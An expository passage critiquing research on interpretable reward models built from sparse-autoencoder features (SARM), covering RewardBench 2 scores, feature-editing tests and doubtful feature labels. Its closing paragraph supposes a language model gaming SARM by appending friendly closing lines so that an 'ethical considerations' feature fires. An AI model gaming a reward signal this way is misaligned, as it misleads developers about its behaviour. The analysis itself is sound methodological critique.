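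In a small test, Shi and colleagues changed one feature directly. Multiplying its activation by five raised the reward of the chosen answers by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs, compared with 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. The feature therefore affects the reward, mainly on safety pairs, as it should. But these averages cover only the chosen answers, so they don't show the effect on preferences, which depend on the difference in reward between the two answers in a pair.

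### A reward built from features

Several of the same researchers also built a reward model that has no other inputs to its score than features. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, call it SARM. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence to get features for whole statements rather than single words. They then discarded all the layers above and attached a linear head to the features:

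reward = Σ wᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i at the end of the answer, and wᵢ is its weight. As in an ordinary feature classifier, the score leaves out the reconstruction error. Training used about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and adjusted the head and the layers below the autoencoder, but kept the encoder fixed.

On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the same benchmark, the largest SARM (4.3 billion parameters) scored 73.6. Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model with 7.5 billion parameters, scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. Most of SARM's lead over the Skywork model comes from one of the six categories, questions with several equally good answers, where it scored 79.6 against 71.7. It scored lower on safety, at 91.3 against 94.2. Two smaller SARMs scored 62.5 and 64.2 overall.

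These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the features, because the models also differ in other ways. They lack a control that uses the same shortened Llama model with an ordinary head. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. The pretrained features therefore help, but the model still scored higher than GPT-4o (64.9) without them.

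A random layer can do this well partly because the layers below it keep training and can learn to produce activations that make arbitrary units useful. The layers below the pretrained encoder can do the same. The encoder's weights stay fixed, but its inputs change during training, so a feature can drift away from what it originally detected. Joint training of concept bottlenecks carries a similar risk. GPT-4o wrote SARM's labels after its training, so they at least describe the finished units.

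Some of those labels are doubtful. One feature with a positive weight is labelled "ethical considerations". One of its three published examples warns against asking for sensitive information by email, but another is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Two other features, labelled "calculations and programming" and "general advice", share an example sentence about reusable code.

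To test whether they could change the model's preferences, the researchers took the feature most strongly associated with safe answers in a set of labelled pairs and multiplied its weight by a constant m. For any answer, this changes the reward by

(m − 1)·wᵢ·zᵢ

Rewards for the chosen answers to safety prompts rose visibly, while those for all other answers barely moved, as Zhang and colleagues had predicted. A linear head guarantees this change wherever the feature is active, so the new finding is that the feature is active mostly on good answers to safety prompts.

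The result doesn't show whether any preference changed. If the edit adds 0.3 to the rewards of both answers in a pair, the reward model still prefers the same one. The "other" answers include the rejected answers to safety prompts, but also the answers to every unrelated prompt, which could hide a shift in the rejected answers' rewards. The researchers published the two distributions of rewards, but not the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly before and after the edit. They also didn't try the same edit on a random feature. They chose the feature by its activations on labelled pairs, so the name GPT-4o gave it had no influence on the result.

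The feature names would matter more if someone trained a language model with SARM, which Zhang and colleagues did not do. If the "ethical considerations" feature responds to friendly closing lines, the language model could raise its score by ending every answer with one, and a developer reading the explanations would think that its answers were becoming more ethical. A simple test would be to add such a line to a few hundred answers and measure how the feature's activation changes.
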